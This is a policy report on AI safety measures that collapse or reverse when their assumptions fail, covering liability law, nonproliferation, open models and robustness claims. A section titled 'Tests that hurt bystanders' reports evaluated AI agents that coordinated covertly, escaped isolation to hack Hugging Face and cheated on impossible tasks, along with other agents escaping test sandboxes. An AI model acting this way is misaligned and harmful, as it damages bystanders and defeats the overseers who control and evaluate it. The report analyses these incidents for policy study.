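# Collapse and reversal: AI safety measures that become worthless or harmful when their assumptions fail

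## What safety measures assume, and two ways they fail

An AI safety measure is anything people do to reduce harm from artificial intelligence, such as a research programme, a test on a new model, a company's promise about when it will stop, or a law. Each measure is based on a threat model, an account of who or what causes the harm, how, and under what conditions. Each also depends on scenario assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for the measure to work. Advocates state some of these assumptions and leave others out, often because they seem too obvious to mention. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the policies leading AI companies publish about testing and safeguarding their most advanced models rest on an unstated assumption that prevention will succeed. The policies contain little about how companies and governments would respond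 together if it failed.

In pre-release testing, a developer checks a new model for dangerous abilities or faults and holds the model back if it finds any. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, compares the practice to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those products mainly endanger the customer, so a check before the sale comes in time. The threat model behind pre-release testing is that harm reaches people through the product they use, and the scenario assumption is that little goes wrong before the release date.

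Unlike a toy, an AI model can be put to work before it is released. Developers can use a new model inside the company to write code and run experiments, where it might sabotage research, copy itself to outside computers or win over human helpers. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* says that testing before release "does nothing to catch AI systems misbehaving during training or while being used internally". Even an excellent test with accurate results comes too late to prevent that harm.

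That is an example of collapse, in which a measure's protective effect falls to about zero because an assumption about the scenario fails. In a reversal, the failed assumption makes the measure itself harmful. For example, a policy that restricts access to AI can strengthen the few who keep access, and they may turn out to be the danger.

This report uses the labels "collapse" and "reversal" for convenience. Writers on AI policy mostly discuss the two failures separately, and when they mention both in one sentence, the distinction matters little to their point. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, remarks that some safety rules may bring negligible benefits "or even be counterproductive", and Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, warns of rules that are "either ineffectively permissive or counterproductively restrictive". In both places he is arguing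 against regulation by detailed rules, and either failure supports his argument. The distinction matters more to someone choosing between measures, because a rule of thumb that accepts any measure that does no harm in the scenarios considered will exclude measures that reverse in those scenarios but accept measures that collapse.

### Liability law and what it needs

Liability law is a more useful example than testing because its leading advocate has written at length about where it stops working. AI developers and their customers get most of the benefits of a more capable model, while much of the risk falls on people who had no say. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. Liability law does this, which gives developers who expect to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them.

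How much the developer pays depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability the developer pays even if it was careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, explains strict liability with the example of a neighbour's pet tiger. If the tiger bites off your hand, the owner owes you compensation, whatever precautions the owner took. American law applies strict liability to activities it classes as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite.

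The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would put the development of the most powerful AI models in the same class. It covers developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The bill counts harm as catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or if it significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the bill's purpose as giving developers a "powerful incentive to make their models safe before release".

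National politicians have taken up similar ideas. On 30 September, several US senators from both parties argued that the makers and users of advanced models should face civil and criminal liability (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, a House Democrat put forward a draft bill to make suing AI developers easier (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

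All of this works only if the developer believes, when it decides how careful to be, that carelessness will cost it money later. Several things must be true for that belief to be reasonable.

Legal liability for AI harms assumes that somebody will be able to sue. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the host points out that it would be too late to go to court after the end of the world. Weil agrees and extends the point to disasters that leave people alive but wreck the legal system. He calls such harms "practically non-compensable".

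Liability also assumes that the developer can pay for the damage it causes. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if its assets fall short of that damage. A company worth $50 billion has the same amount to lose from a $100 billion disaster as from a $10 trillion one, so liability gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the standard correction, compulsory insurance. The company then pays for expected losses in advance and over time, through premiums that reflect the risk. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against damages it would never pay.

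Weil has another correction, aimed at disasters too large for anyone to insure. Courts should look for near misses: cases in which an AI system did a modest amount of harm in a way that could easily have been far worse. He imagines a system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, which makes $10 million in compensation. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages. The developer pays for the catastrophe it risked while there is still a court to make it pay. (Courts would have to change their practice first, since they normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and dislike awards that are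 a large multiple of the compensation.)

The scheme deals with the courtroom problem by adding a new scenario assumption, that near misses come before the catastrophe. Weil acknowledges that developers and their insurers may rationally take far too much risk if they can be confident that no such warning shots will occur. He sees no strong reason to expect this, but he offers little evidence against it, and an AI system capable of biding its time would produce few warnings.

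### What liability contributes in a race

The AI Futures Project is a research group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development and is best known for *AI 2027*. In October 2025, its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed a test for policy ideas. A policy's advocate writes a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether each actor is following its own incentives. The group thinks many proposals fail this test, and gives liability as one example.

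In the *AI 2027* scenario, an American company, OpenBrain, is using a system named Agent-4 internally to make its AI research go fifty times faster. OpenBrain does not know whether Agent-4 is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and lose the lead to DeepCent. The AI Futures Project looks for a point where a strict liability law passed in 2026 would change the outcome and finds none. The law may have stopped some risky public releases earlier, but it does not help with the decision whether to shut down Agent-4.

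The trouble lies in OpenBrain's incentives, since it is comparing damages that it may never have to pay with the near-certain loss of the race. Extending the law to unreleased models such as Agent-4 would not help much. The Future of Life Institute bill already names development and training as well as release, and OpenBrain would face the same comparison under it, even though it would be liable for a catastrophe that began in its own data centre.

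Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out a similar decision mathematically. Two rivals are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The prize is worth V. Deployment costs I and turns out safely with probability π; otherwise both rivals suffer a catastrophe of size D. The runner-up gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

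- for the one who deploys first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the runner-up: SπV − (1 − π)D

A rival prefers to go first when the upper expression exceeds the lower. Both contain the same catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, because each rival expects to suffer the catastrophe whoever deploys. The term cancels, so a rival prefers to go first when V exceeds I / [π(1 − 2S)], however large the catastrophe would be.

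Liability can restore the deterrent to early deployment, because a legal penalty falls only on whoever deploys. Tan does not think a penalty for a catastrophe would work, as nobody would be alive to pay it. He instead proposes that developers post a deposit, P, which they forfeit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The threshold then rises to [I + (1 − π)P] / [π(1 − 2S)], so any deposit makes early deployment somewhat less attractive. P would have to equal 2D to align the decision with the two rivals' joint interests, but for a global catastrophe that is more than any company or state has.

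Suppose deployment costs 10 and succeeds half the time, and the runner-up gets nothing. A company will then deploy only if it values the prize above 20. A smaller deposit of 10 raises that threshold to 30. A company that values the prize at 25 will now wait, but one that values it at 1,000 will still deploy. Tan concludes that in the second case, forfeiting the deposit can be a rational price for strategic dominance. So liability can change a close decision but has almost no effect when a company sees the prize as enormous, as the racers in *AI 2027* do.

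The result depends heavily on the assumption that second place is worth nothing. If the runner-up keeps a quarter of the prize, the same two thresholds become 40 and 60, and the deposit moves the decision twice as far. It is unclear whether real developers face anything like a winner-takes-all contest, and how fast the race is moving. IFP, a US think tank, examined the speed of the race in 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare ways of pacing automated AI research. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation of that research. People understand less well how much this would accelerate AI capabilities and how dangerous it would be.

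The AI Futures Project criticizes only those advocates of liability who have a race and a misaligned AI in mind. It accepts the replies of advocates who reject that scenario, or who worry mainly about malicious use, where a human criminal does the damage and the courts survive to deal with the developer.

Weil argues that liability works even when people disagree deeply about the risks. Nobody has to agree on their size in advance, because the payments rise and fall with the injuries that actually occur. This is an advantage over rules that a legislature must set beforehand. But liability still depends on other assumptions, namely that a court exists, that the defendant has money, and that the money matters to the person making the decision.

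### Partial failure, and failure in both directions

Collapse is the extreme case, because most measures lose only part of their effect when an assumption fails. A measure that addresses several threats can also stop working against one of them while still working against the others. In the OpenBrain scenario, liability law still compensates the victims of ordinary accidents. The claim that the law is worthless there applies only to the loss of control over a misaligned AI in a race, and it always needs that qualification.

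*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes further conditions whose failure would make liability partly ineffective. If governments take over the leading AI companies, officials will make the decisions, and they respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of damages. If a foreign developer has few assets in the country where the injuries happen, a judgment against it may be impossible to enforce. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues more broadly that liability regimes confined to one territory are increasingly inadequate for harm that crosses borders. Some causal chains are also too long for any court to assign liability. If one company publishes details of its methods, its rivals catch up, and the leader responds by cutting corners, someone hurt by the leader's next system cannot sensibly sue the company that published.

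Another kind of partial failure is less visible. The cheapest ways to prevent small accidents, whose damages can be paid, may do little to prevent large ones. Weil mentions this possibility but doubts it is likely. If it happened, the accident figures would improve but the risk of catastrophe would not change.

The same law can also reverse. A strong liability rule in one country assumes that developers will stay within reach of its courts, but the rule may push AI development into countries without one. The law merely collapses if the developers who move, or the foreign rivals who take their place, are about as careful as developers were before the law. If they are less careful, it reverses and makes things worse.

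*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) describes a different way for a safety measure to reverse, through the cost of insurance. Strict liability may well reduce risk compared with negligence, because victims find negligence hard to prove. But in Geistfeld's analysis, it also greatly raises what the people the law protects must spend to insure themselves against injury. If the gain in safety is smaller than that extra cost, the rule leaves those people worse off, even without a catastrophe or an arms race.

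Two criticisms of liability law both involve the race with China. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that under a system built on lawsuits, judges and juries without expertise would probably write the first substantive standards for AI, creating uncertainty for the industry and the whole economy. The paper argues that America could perhaps bear this in normal conditions, but not while competing with China. It treats liability as a burden in the race, whereas in the AI Futures Project's scenario liability has no bearing on the race because OpenBrain ignores the law. The two criticisms cannot both be right about the same decision, since a law that OpenBrain ignores does not slow it down, but they can be right about different periods. A law might delay American developers for some years, while their lead is comfortable and they still follow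 legal advice, and then stop constraining them in the last months, when restraint would have been most valuable. Whether the delay did harm would depend on how the developers used the time.

### Worthless compared with what

Geistfeld claims that strict liability can leave people worse off than negligence would. He does not compare it with having no liability law, and that comparison might give a different result. Every judgment that a measure is useful, worthless or harmful depends on a baseline, which is the alternative the measure is compared with. Three baselines are in common use, and people seldom say which one they have chosen.

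One baseline for judging a safety measure is doing nothing. This comparison looks at how much harm occurs with and without the measure, and ignores the measure's cost. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses this baseline in five scenarios for policymakers who want to test their assumptions. The scenarios leave out any policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. A policy that changes nothing scores zero against this baseline, so it looks harmless.

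Another baseline is leaving the money unspent. Unspent money is still available next year, when people may know more about which threats are real. Against this baseline, a measure with no effect is a loss equal to the value of having kept the money. Other resources can be lost in the same way, such as a legislative session spent on a liability bill that has no effect.

The strictest baseline is the best alternative use of the same resources. A measure with no effect is neutral only when compared with doing nothing. If another measure would have prevented a good deal of harm, choosing the ineffective one means losing all of that benefit. Economists call this loss the opportunity cost.

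Mengesha uses two of these baselines in one paper. He proposes a public registry where AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses to possible crises. He asks readers to judge such arrangements by whether they improve coordination relative to the status quo, which compares them with doing nothing. Earlier, when arguing that preparation for failure deserves more attention, he asks where additional effort would help most, which compares each option with the best alternative. Both comparisons are fair, but the registry could improve coordination and still be a worse use of effort than the best alternative.

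Much of the dispute over liability is also about which baseline to compare it with. Weil wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who give liability an important but subsidiary role until meaningful regulation arrives. All four think liability is better than nothing, but they disagree about how it compares with regulation. Comparing a measure with its alternatives can make its collapse look less serious as well as more serious. Weil admits that liability starts to break down if governments nationalise AI companies, but points out that most administrative regulation would too. When the same failed assumption also defeats the alternatives, little is lost by having chosen the measure that collapsed.

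This example uses invented numbers to make the comparisons exact. A budget can fund one of three measures, A, B or C. Payoffs are measured in units of harm averted compared with spending nothing, and they exclude the value of the money itself. Unlike C, A and B both depend on a single assumption about the scenario.

| Measure | If the assumption holds | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
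| B | 12 | −6 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

When the assumption fails, A collapses and B reverses. B's failure is plain from the table, where its negative score means that it caused six units of harm that would not have happened if the budget had gone unspent. A's failure is easier to miss because A does no damage, but its funder has spent the whole budget on nothing and could have averted four units of harm by funding C.

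The same scheme covers partial failure. If the assumption half holds and A averts 3 units, its supporters can truthfully say that it has a measurable benefit, but C is still a better use of the budget.

This doesn't make A a bad choice in advance. If the assumption is nearly certain to hold, A's 10 is better than C's 4, and B is better than both. The six numbers in the table are enough to calculate the break-even probabilities, at which two measures are equally good.

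## How a safety measure turns harmful

The example assigned Measure B a score of −6 to illustrate a harmful measure. A real measure can do harm only if it keeps acting in a world where its effect is bad or falls on people its designers never considered.

### Restricting who can have powerful AI

In AI policy, nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear treaties, covers any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls on advanced chips, licence requirements for building large models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Developers cannot take these models back once they have published them.

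In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because governments can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands. But they expect AI to be a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, which means it will be very important but will spread slowly through the economy and stay under the control of the people who use it. In that case, the danger comes from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, and nonproliferation makes that danger worse by leaving powerful AI with only a few owners.

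Nonproliferation, which restricts advanced AI to a few developers, assumes that the main threat is the AI itself rather than whoever owns it. If that is wrong, the restriction does harm in several ways. The remaining developers face less competition and gain power over everyone who depends on them. Many products come to run on the same few models, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product that uses that model, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers lose the access they need to study safety. Restriction can also weaken computer security by limiting access to software that finds security flaws. Both attackers and defenders use such software, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it helps defenders more.

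A well-meant safety regulation can concentrate power without banning anything. Helen Toner, the interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, made this point on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. Strict safety requirements may be so hard to meet that they keep newcomers out and protect the leading companies. Some people who fear human extinction see that as an advantage, since two companies can coordinate more easily than ten. Toner understands this reasoning but worries that if the restriction works and humanity avoids the catastrophe, a very small group will hold an extremely powerful technology, and such arrangements have usually gone badly for everyone else. The failed assumption is that the concentration of power will end when the danger does. Toner doesn't favour unrestricted access either,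 and says she does not really know how to avoid the problem.

Restriction may also do more harm when it works badly. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the world could more or less enforce nuclear nonproliferation because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and that AI has no equivalent. They estimate that open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a government that wants to keep a capability out of reach has to keep adding restrictions on open weights, online access to capable models, and eventually what researchers may publish.

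Toner expects the same escalation, because the computing power needed to match a given model falls quickly once somebody has built it. The image-recognition system AlexNet was very hard to build in 2012 and is now easy and cheap. She told 80,000 Hours that nonproliferation against criminals and terrorists "won't work, and it will be very invasive and very authoritarian". If she is right, this measure collapses and reverses at the same time, because determined attackers get the model anyway while ordinary users live with the restrictions.

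Toner would rather use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between learning that a dangerous capability will become widely available and when it does. Society could use that time to build defences. Her host, Rob Wiblin, objected that there may be no adequate defence against engineered pandemics, which would leave restriction as the only option. Toner accepted that her approach might fail, especially if the buffer is short, but denied that this makes restriction workable. She also proposes the buffer only for misuse by people, not for AI that acts against its makers.

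Kapoor and Narayanan give encryption as a historical example. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it. It also proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later governments undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Permanent restrictions would probably have made everybody less secure. Because the restrictions were lifted, the case is better evidence of a reversal narrowly avoided than of one that occurred.

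The American export controls on chips for China are a more recent case, and harder to assess. They could push China to build its own chip industry and end its dependence on American suppliers. Toner's centre did research that informed some of the controls, so she isn't neutral. She thinks the controls on chip-making machines barely changed China's attitude, because by 2015 at the latest its government assumed that the United States would cut it off. She is less sure about the controls on the chips themselves.

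The aim of the controls has also changed. American officials first talked about China's military and its human rights abuses, and later about its ability to build the most advanced AI. By the time of the interview, the White House's AI adviser was defining victory as a larger share of the chip market, which means selling China more chips. As long as the aim keeps changing, nobody can determine whether the controls have worked, done nothing or backfired.

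### The same problem with open models

Narayanan and Kapoor also apply their argument to their own proposals. They favour resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Their proposals include promoting competition, including through open model releases, and having several regulators instead of one. They say these measures would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control.

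Releasing models openly is a safety measure that becomes harmful if AI does not remain a tool. Suppose a developer publishes a model, and thousands of people run and build on copies of it. If one of the resulting systems pursues goals of its own, no company or government can switch off every copy. The harm then falls on everyone, including people who never used the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend adopting such measures cautiously while improving governments' readiness to change course. That readiness helps less with open models than with most policies, because a government can't recall a published model the way it can repeal a licensing law. But concentrated power is also hard to undo, and Toner wants anyone who proposes concentrating it to explain how they would later disperse it.

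The AI Futures Project takes the other side of this dispute. It expects AI to start a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which it thinks comparisons with ordinary technologies will be useless. But its reply to the dilemma depends only partly on that forecast. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the trade-off a strawman, because hardly anybody wants to ban open models while leaving the large companies alone, and most attempts at regulation exempt open-source projects. Real proposals tend to limit what corporations may do, or take the form of treaties, such as an agreement between the United States and China to slow down. These measures reduce both the power of the leading developers and the risk that they lose control of their AI, so they are useful in both futures.

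This is a good answer for some measures, such as a limit on what the largest developers may do, which has no obvious tendency to enrich them. A licence is different, because a large company can afford the paperwork and a new one may not be able to. The AI Futures Project also mentions an agreement between the United States and China to keep chips from rogue states, which would concentrate AI in fewer countries even if not in fewer companies. Whether a restriction concentrates power depends on whom it restricts, which the word "nonproliferation" does not specify.

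The group also doubts that spreading AI widely makes society more resilient. After a terrorist attack, a government can tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. And giving everyone AI for defence doesn't help if the defenders' AI is misaligned.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim, that nonproliferation makes even superintelligence more dangerous. They think centralised control encourages developers to give AI systems more autonomy and more access to private data so that the systems can make safety decisions themselves. If so, restriction would be harmful in both futures and there would be no dilemma. But this claim is hard to reconcile with their admission that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, and their examples concern the design of AI products, which has little bearing on export controls.

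Much of the disagreement is about how likely a loss of control is. Wiblin told Toner that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from one in a thousand to one in two. People near the top of that range will accept a good deal of concentrated power for the sake of survival, while those near the bottom will think the restriction creates more danger than it removes. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such probabilities and prefer policies that are at least harmless if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Both camps support several measures that neither thinks are likely to become harmful, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

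### Side effects of safety work

Holden Karnofsky thinks technical safety research could often backfire, though it looks less likely to because it doesn't take anything away from anyone. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, where his wife is president. In October 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked him whether a well-defined safety project could be clearly more likely to help than to harm, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky said he tended to think they were worse than that, judging by the effect on the whole long-term future. Wiblin thought 60 to 40 was more realistic for some kinds of work when judged by their effects over the next 20 to 50 years, and Karnofsky roughly agreed that narrower goals justify more confidence.

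Alignment research, for instance, may strengthen the wrong people, because it assumes that whoever commands the AI means well. If the research succeeds, AI systems will reliably follow their owners' instructions, including those of an owner who wants to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. In his interview with Toner for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin observed that military equipment that obeyed every order would remove this obstacle. Karnofsky adds that a human dictator might be more likely than a runaway AI to inflict suffering on purpose.

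Wiblin offered another example, based on a paper by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The paper suggests that the United States and China might refrain from a military AI race if each feared that the other had sabotaged its models. Better protection against sabotage would remove that fear and might start the race. Karnofsky thought this was possible but found it just as plausible that frightened governments would go ahead with models they did not trust.

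Safety work can also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. Narayanan and Kapoor say that alignment has been instrumental in the commercial deployment of language models. Revenue from these products can fund the development of more powerful ones. Researchers have raised this worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and more recently about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Concern about safety also played a part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The assumption in each case is that the safety work doesn't much change the pace of AI development.

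Karnofsky, whose family has a large financial stake in Anthropic, concedes part of this. He told 80,000 Hours that progress would slow slightly if everyone who shares his view of the danger left the AI companies, because some of the people improving AI's capabilities are there for the sake of safety. He still thinks their departure would be bad on balance, since rivals who don't believe in the risks would be delighted and would carry on. His conclusion depends on whether those rivals would race just as hard without Anthropic. If they would, Anthropic adds little to the race, but if competition from Anthropic makes them go faster, the extra danger could outweigh the benefits of its safety research.

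Campaigners for a new law assume that their campaign won't strengthen their opponents. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who doubted the catastrophic risks of AI united in 2024, especially during the debate over California's AI safety bill. Some were companies protecting their interests. Others were scholars and advocates of progress, who felt the government was overstepping its authority for reasons that convinced only people who already accepted the bill's premises. When the AI Futures Project wrote its reply, no bill aimed at catastrophic misalignment had become law, so the campaigners had gained no protection and now faced an organised opposition.

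Karnofsky thinks safety measures are unusually likely to turn harmful in AI. Nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, but almost any goal in AI has a coalition working for the opposite. Most AI policies also either centralise or decentralise power. He is sceptical even of measures that only give governments more options, because nobody knows who will be in office when those options are used.

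The evidence for these harms is uneven. Opponents did unite against the Californian bill, but another bill might have united them a year later, and Narayanan and Kapoor belong to the camp whose formation they describe. Alignment techniques clearly helped make chatbots marketable, but nobody in this debate has measured how much sooner more capable AI arrived as a result, or compared that with the reduction in risk. The possibility of a coup by obedient machines still rests on argument alone, as does the worry that confining AI systems would wrong them if they can suffer.

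Wiblin objected to the 51–49 estimate. He found it hard to believe that doubling every kind of AI safety work at once would have only a 51 per cent chance of making the world better. Karnofsky agreed, because random errors average out over many projects. Suppose that each of 10,000 independent projects has a 51 per cent chance of doing one unit of good and a 49 per cent chance of doing one unit of harm. The chance that they do more good than harm overall is about 98 per cent.

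But the projects may not be independent, since those that assume the same scenario will tend to fail together. If they all assume that the owners of AI mean well, and the owners do not, they will mostly do harm, however many there are. Averaging protects the field against mistakes peculiar to one project, such as a researcher annoying an important official, but does little against a shared mistake about where the danger comes from.

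### Tests that hurt bystanders

In the summer of 2026, a safety measure harmed a company that had no part in it. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, reports that OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards to measure their underlying abilities, since testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. But with the safeguards reduced, the public's safety during the test depends heavily on the assumption that the models are contained and nothing they do can reach the outside world.

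In July, OpenAI disclosed that the isolation had failed and that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, coordinated the several-day hack on an unsanctioned message board. The agents were meant to work separately. According to Shivam, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

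Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the test problems were impossible, and that the agents looked for ways to get credit for solving them anyway. They had not set out to attack anybody, but the break-in became part of their research into how the evaluation worked. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that the wider episode went on for two months before anyone noticed, and that it also exposed some of OpenAI's own data to the public internet. OpenAI's technical report calls it the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

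It was the largest such case but not the only one. The Indian Express mentions smaller incidents with rogue agents at Anthropic and Meta. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents in the Anthropic cases escaped from test environments to cheat on their tasks. METR had already documented 44 incidents at the major developers in May. These are evidence that agents often defy their instructions, but they range from escapes to faked results, so only some involve a failure of isolation.

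Outsiders know less about the main incident than the length of the reports suggests. OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to the week of the attack and let the three investigators into its offices for only a few days. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. METR noticed no lies in the model's work but was not confident it would have detected any.

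Hugging Face would clearly have been better off without the evaluation, but it is harder to say whether the public would have been. Agents had already begun leaving notes for one another during training runs in May, so the evaluation was not the only source of the behaviour, and without it OpenAI might have discovered the problem only after customers had the model. The incident was also the kind of warning that Weil's liability scheme depends on. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, as saying that she is not sure there will be another such warning before it is too late. A test can therefore injure a bystander and still do more good than harm. OpenAI responded by slowing some of its research and strengthening its security and monitoring.

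### Why people notice reversal

The Hugging Face incident had an identifiable victim, a date and a cause that investigators could look for. Within weeks, METR had produced a 91-page report and OpenAI a 38-page one. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of a bill on AI oversight, told The Indian Express that companies should have to report such failures. METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants them to answer questions such as which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether something in the training led to the behaviour. Such investigations begin only after an incident. If the same evaluation had stayed isolated and missed a dangerous ability, there would have been no incident for Hugging Face to report or METR to investigate.

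Slow reversals are harder to notice. If a licensing law gradually leaves three companies in control of an industry, many people are harmed, but none of them can identify when it happened, and the companies will say they won by making better products.

A measure that achieves nothing gets even less attention than one that does harm, including from people who think about these problems professionally. In a discussion for 80,000 Hours about how likely this work was to help or harm, Wiblin said that almost all of it would most likely turn out not to matter. Karnofsky responded by returning to the ways it might do harm.

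## What claims of robustness count

Nearly everyone who writes about AI policy admits that nobody knows how AI will develop, so many recommend measures they call "robust" or "no regret", which are supposed to be safe choices whatever happens. These terms cover several different requirements, and a measure can meet some of them and still collapse when its assumptions fail.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor ask policymakers to prefer policies that remain "helpful, or at least not harmful" if the key assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. A measure passes this no-harm test if it does no harm in any of the scenarios considered. Measures that collapse still pass, because they only have to be "not harmful".

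Narayanan and Kapoor arrive at this criterion after rejecting the more familiar approach of estimating how likely each future is and choosing the policy with the best average result. A car insurer can base its probabilities on past accidents, and a poker player can calculate them from the rules. AI catastrophes have no comparable record and no precise model, so the published estimates are personal judgments and often differ by orders of magnitude. The consequences of each policy are just as uncertain. People also disagree about values. Some think extinction is unfathomably bad because it would prevent all the lives that might have followed, and a calculation that includes a near-infinite loss tends to give absurd results.

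The same essay lists "no regret" policies, which it describes as helpful regardless of the future of AI. They include protecting the free press and labour markets, funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government, improving AI literacy, building early warning systems and encouraging defenders to adopt AI. This standard is stricter than the no-harm test because it excludes any policy that does nothing in some possible future.

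Some of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor say would help in every future may not. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI defences are no use when the defenders' AI is misaligned, then encouraging defenders to adopt AI will not help in that future and could make things worse. AI literacy helps when the danger is fraud or careless use, but it would do little about a system that escapes from a developer's servers before the public has heard of it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not go through the futures one by one, so the reader has to take their claim on trust.

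They also don't estimate the cost of anything in the list. This hardly matters for some entries, such as a law protecting whistleblowers, which is cheap and doesn't stop a government from doing everything else they recommend. But protecting the free press and labour markets could be expensive. The label "no regret" obscures the fact that a policy can help a little in every future and may still be a poor use of money in all of them.

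### Agreement between rival camps

In 2025, three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor for Asterisk, after the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together. The article grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

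They describe many actions as "sensible in any possible future world". They all want more research on alignment, independent audits of advanced models and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that current AI systems should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions, and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to make its AI rapidly more capable.

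Everyone in the group also wants methods of controlling AI that would work even if alignment is never solved. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect these methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which is the situation they worry about most, but they support the methods because weaker systems will come first. The agreed list therefore includes a measure that some of its supporters expect to collapse in an important scenario.

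They have good reason to support it, since controls that work for five years are worth having. But the group's agreement about policy comes in large part from its agreement about the near future. Even the *AI 2027* forecasters consider AI a normal technology until it can do virtually everything a top human can, and when they wrote the article, their median dates for that ranged from 2030 to 2035. Both camps can therefore consider a measure sensible now even if one of them expects it to be worthless later. Asterisk published neither the measures' costs nor scores for how they would perform in each future.

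### Twenty options and five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, scored its proposals. CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends twenty policy options for Europe and claims that each performs well in all five of its scenarios. In Plateau, AI progress slows; in Big AI, a few companies dominate; in Arms Race, the United States and China compete; in Diplomacy, a serious incident leads governments to cooperate; and in Takeoff, AI systems fully automate their own research.

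Seven members of the CFG team began with more than forty proposals. They scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and how hard it would be to carry out. They also judged which scenarios would make it particularly valuable and which might make it counterproductive, and each member named a personal top ten.

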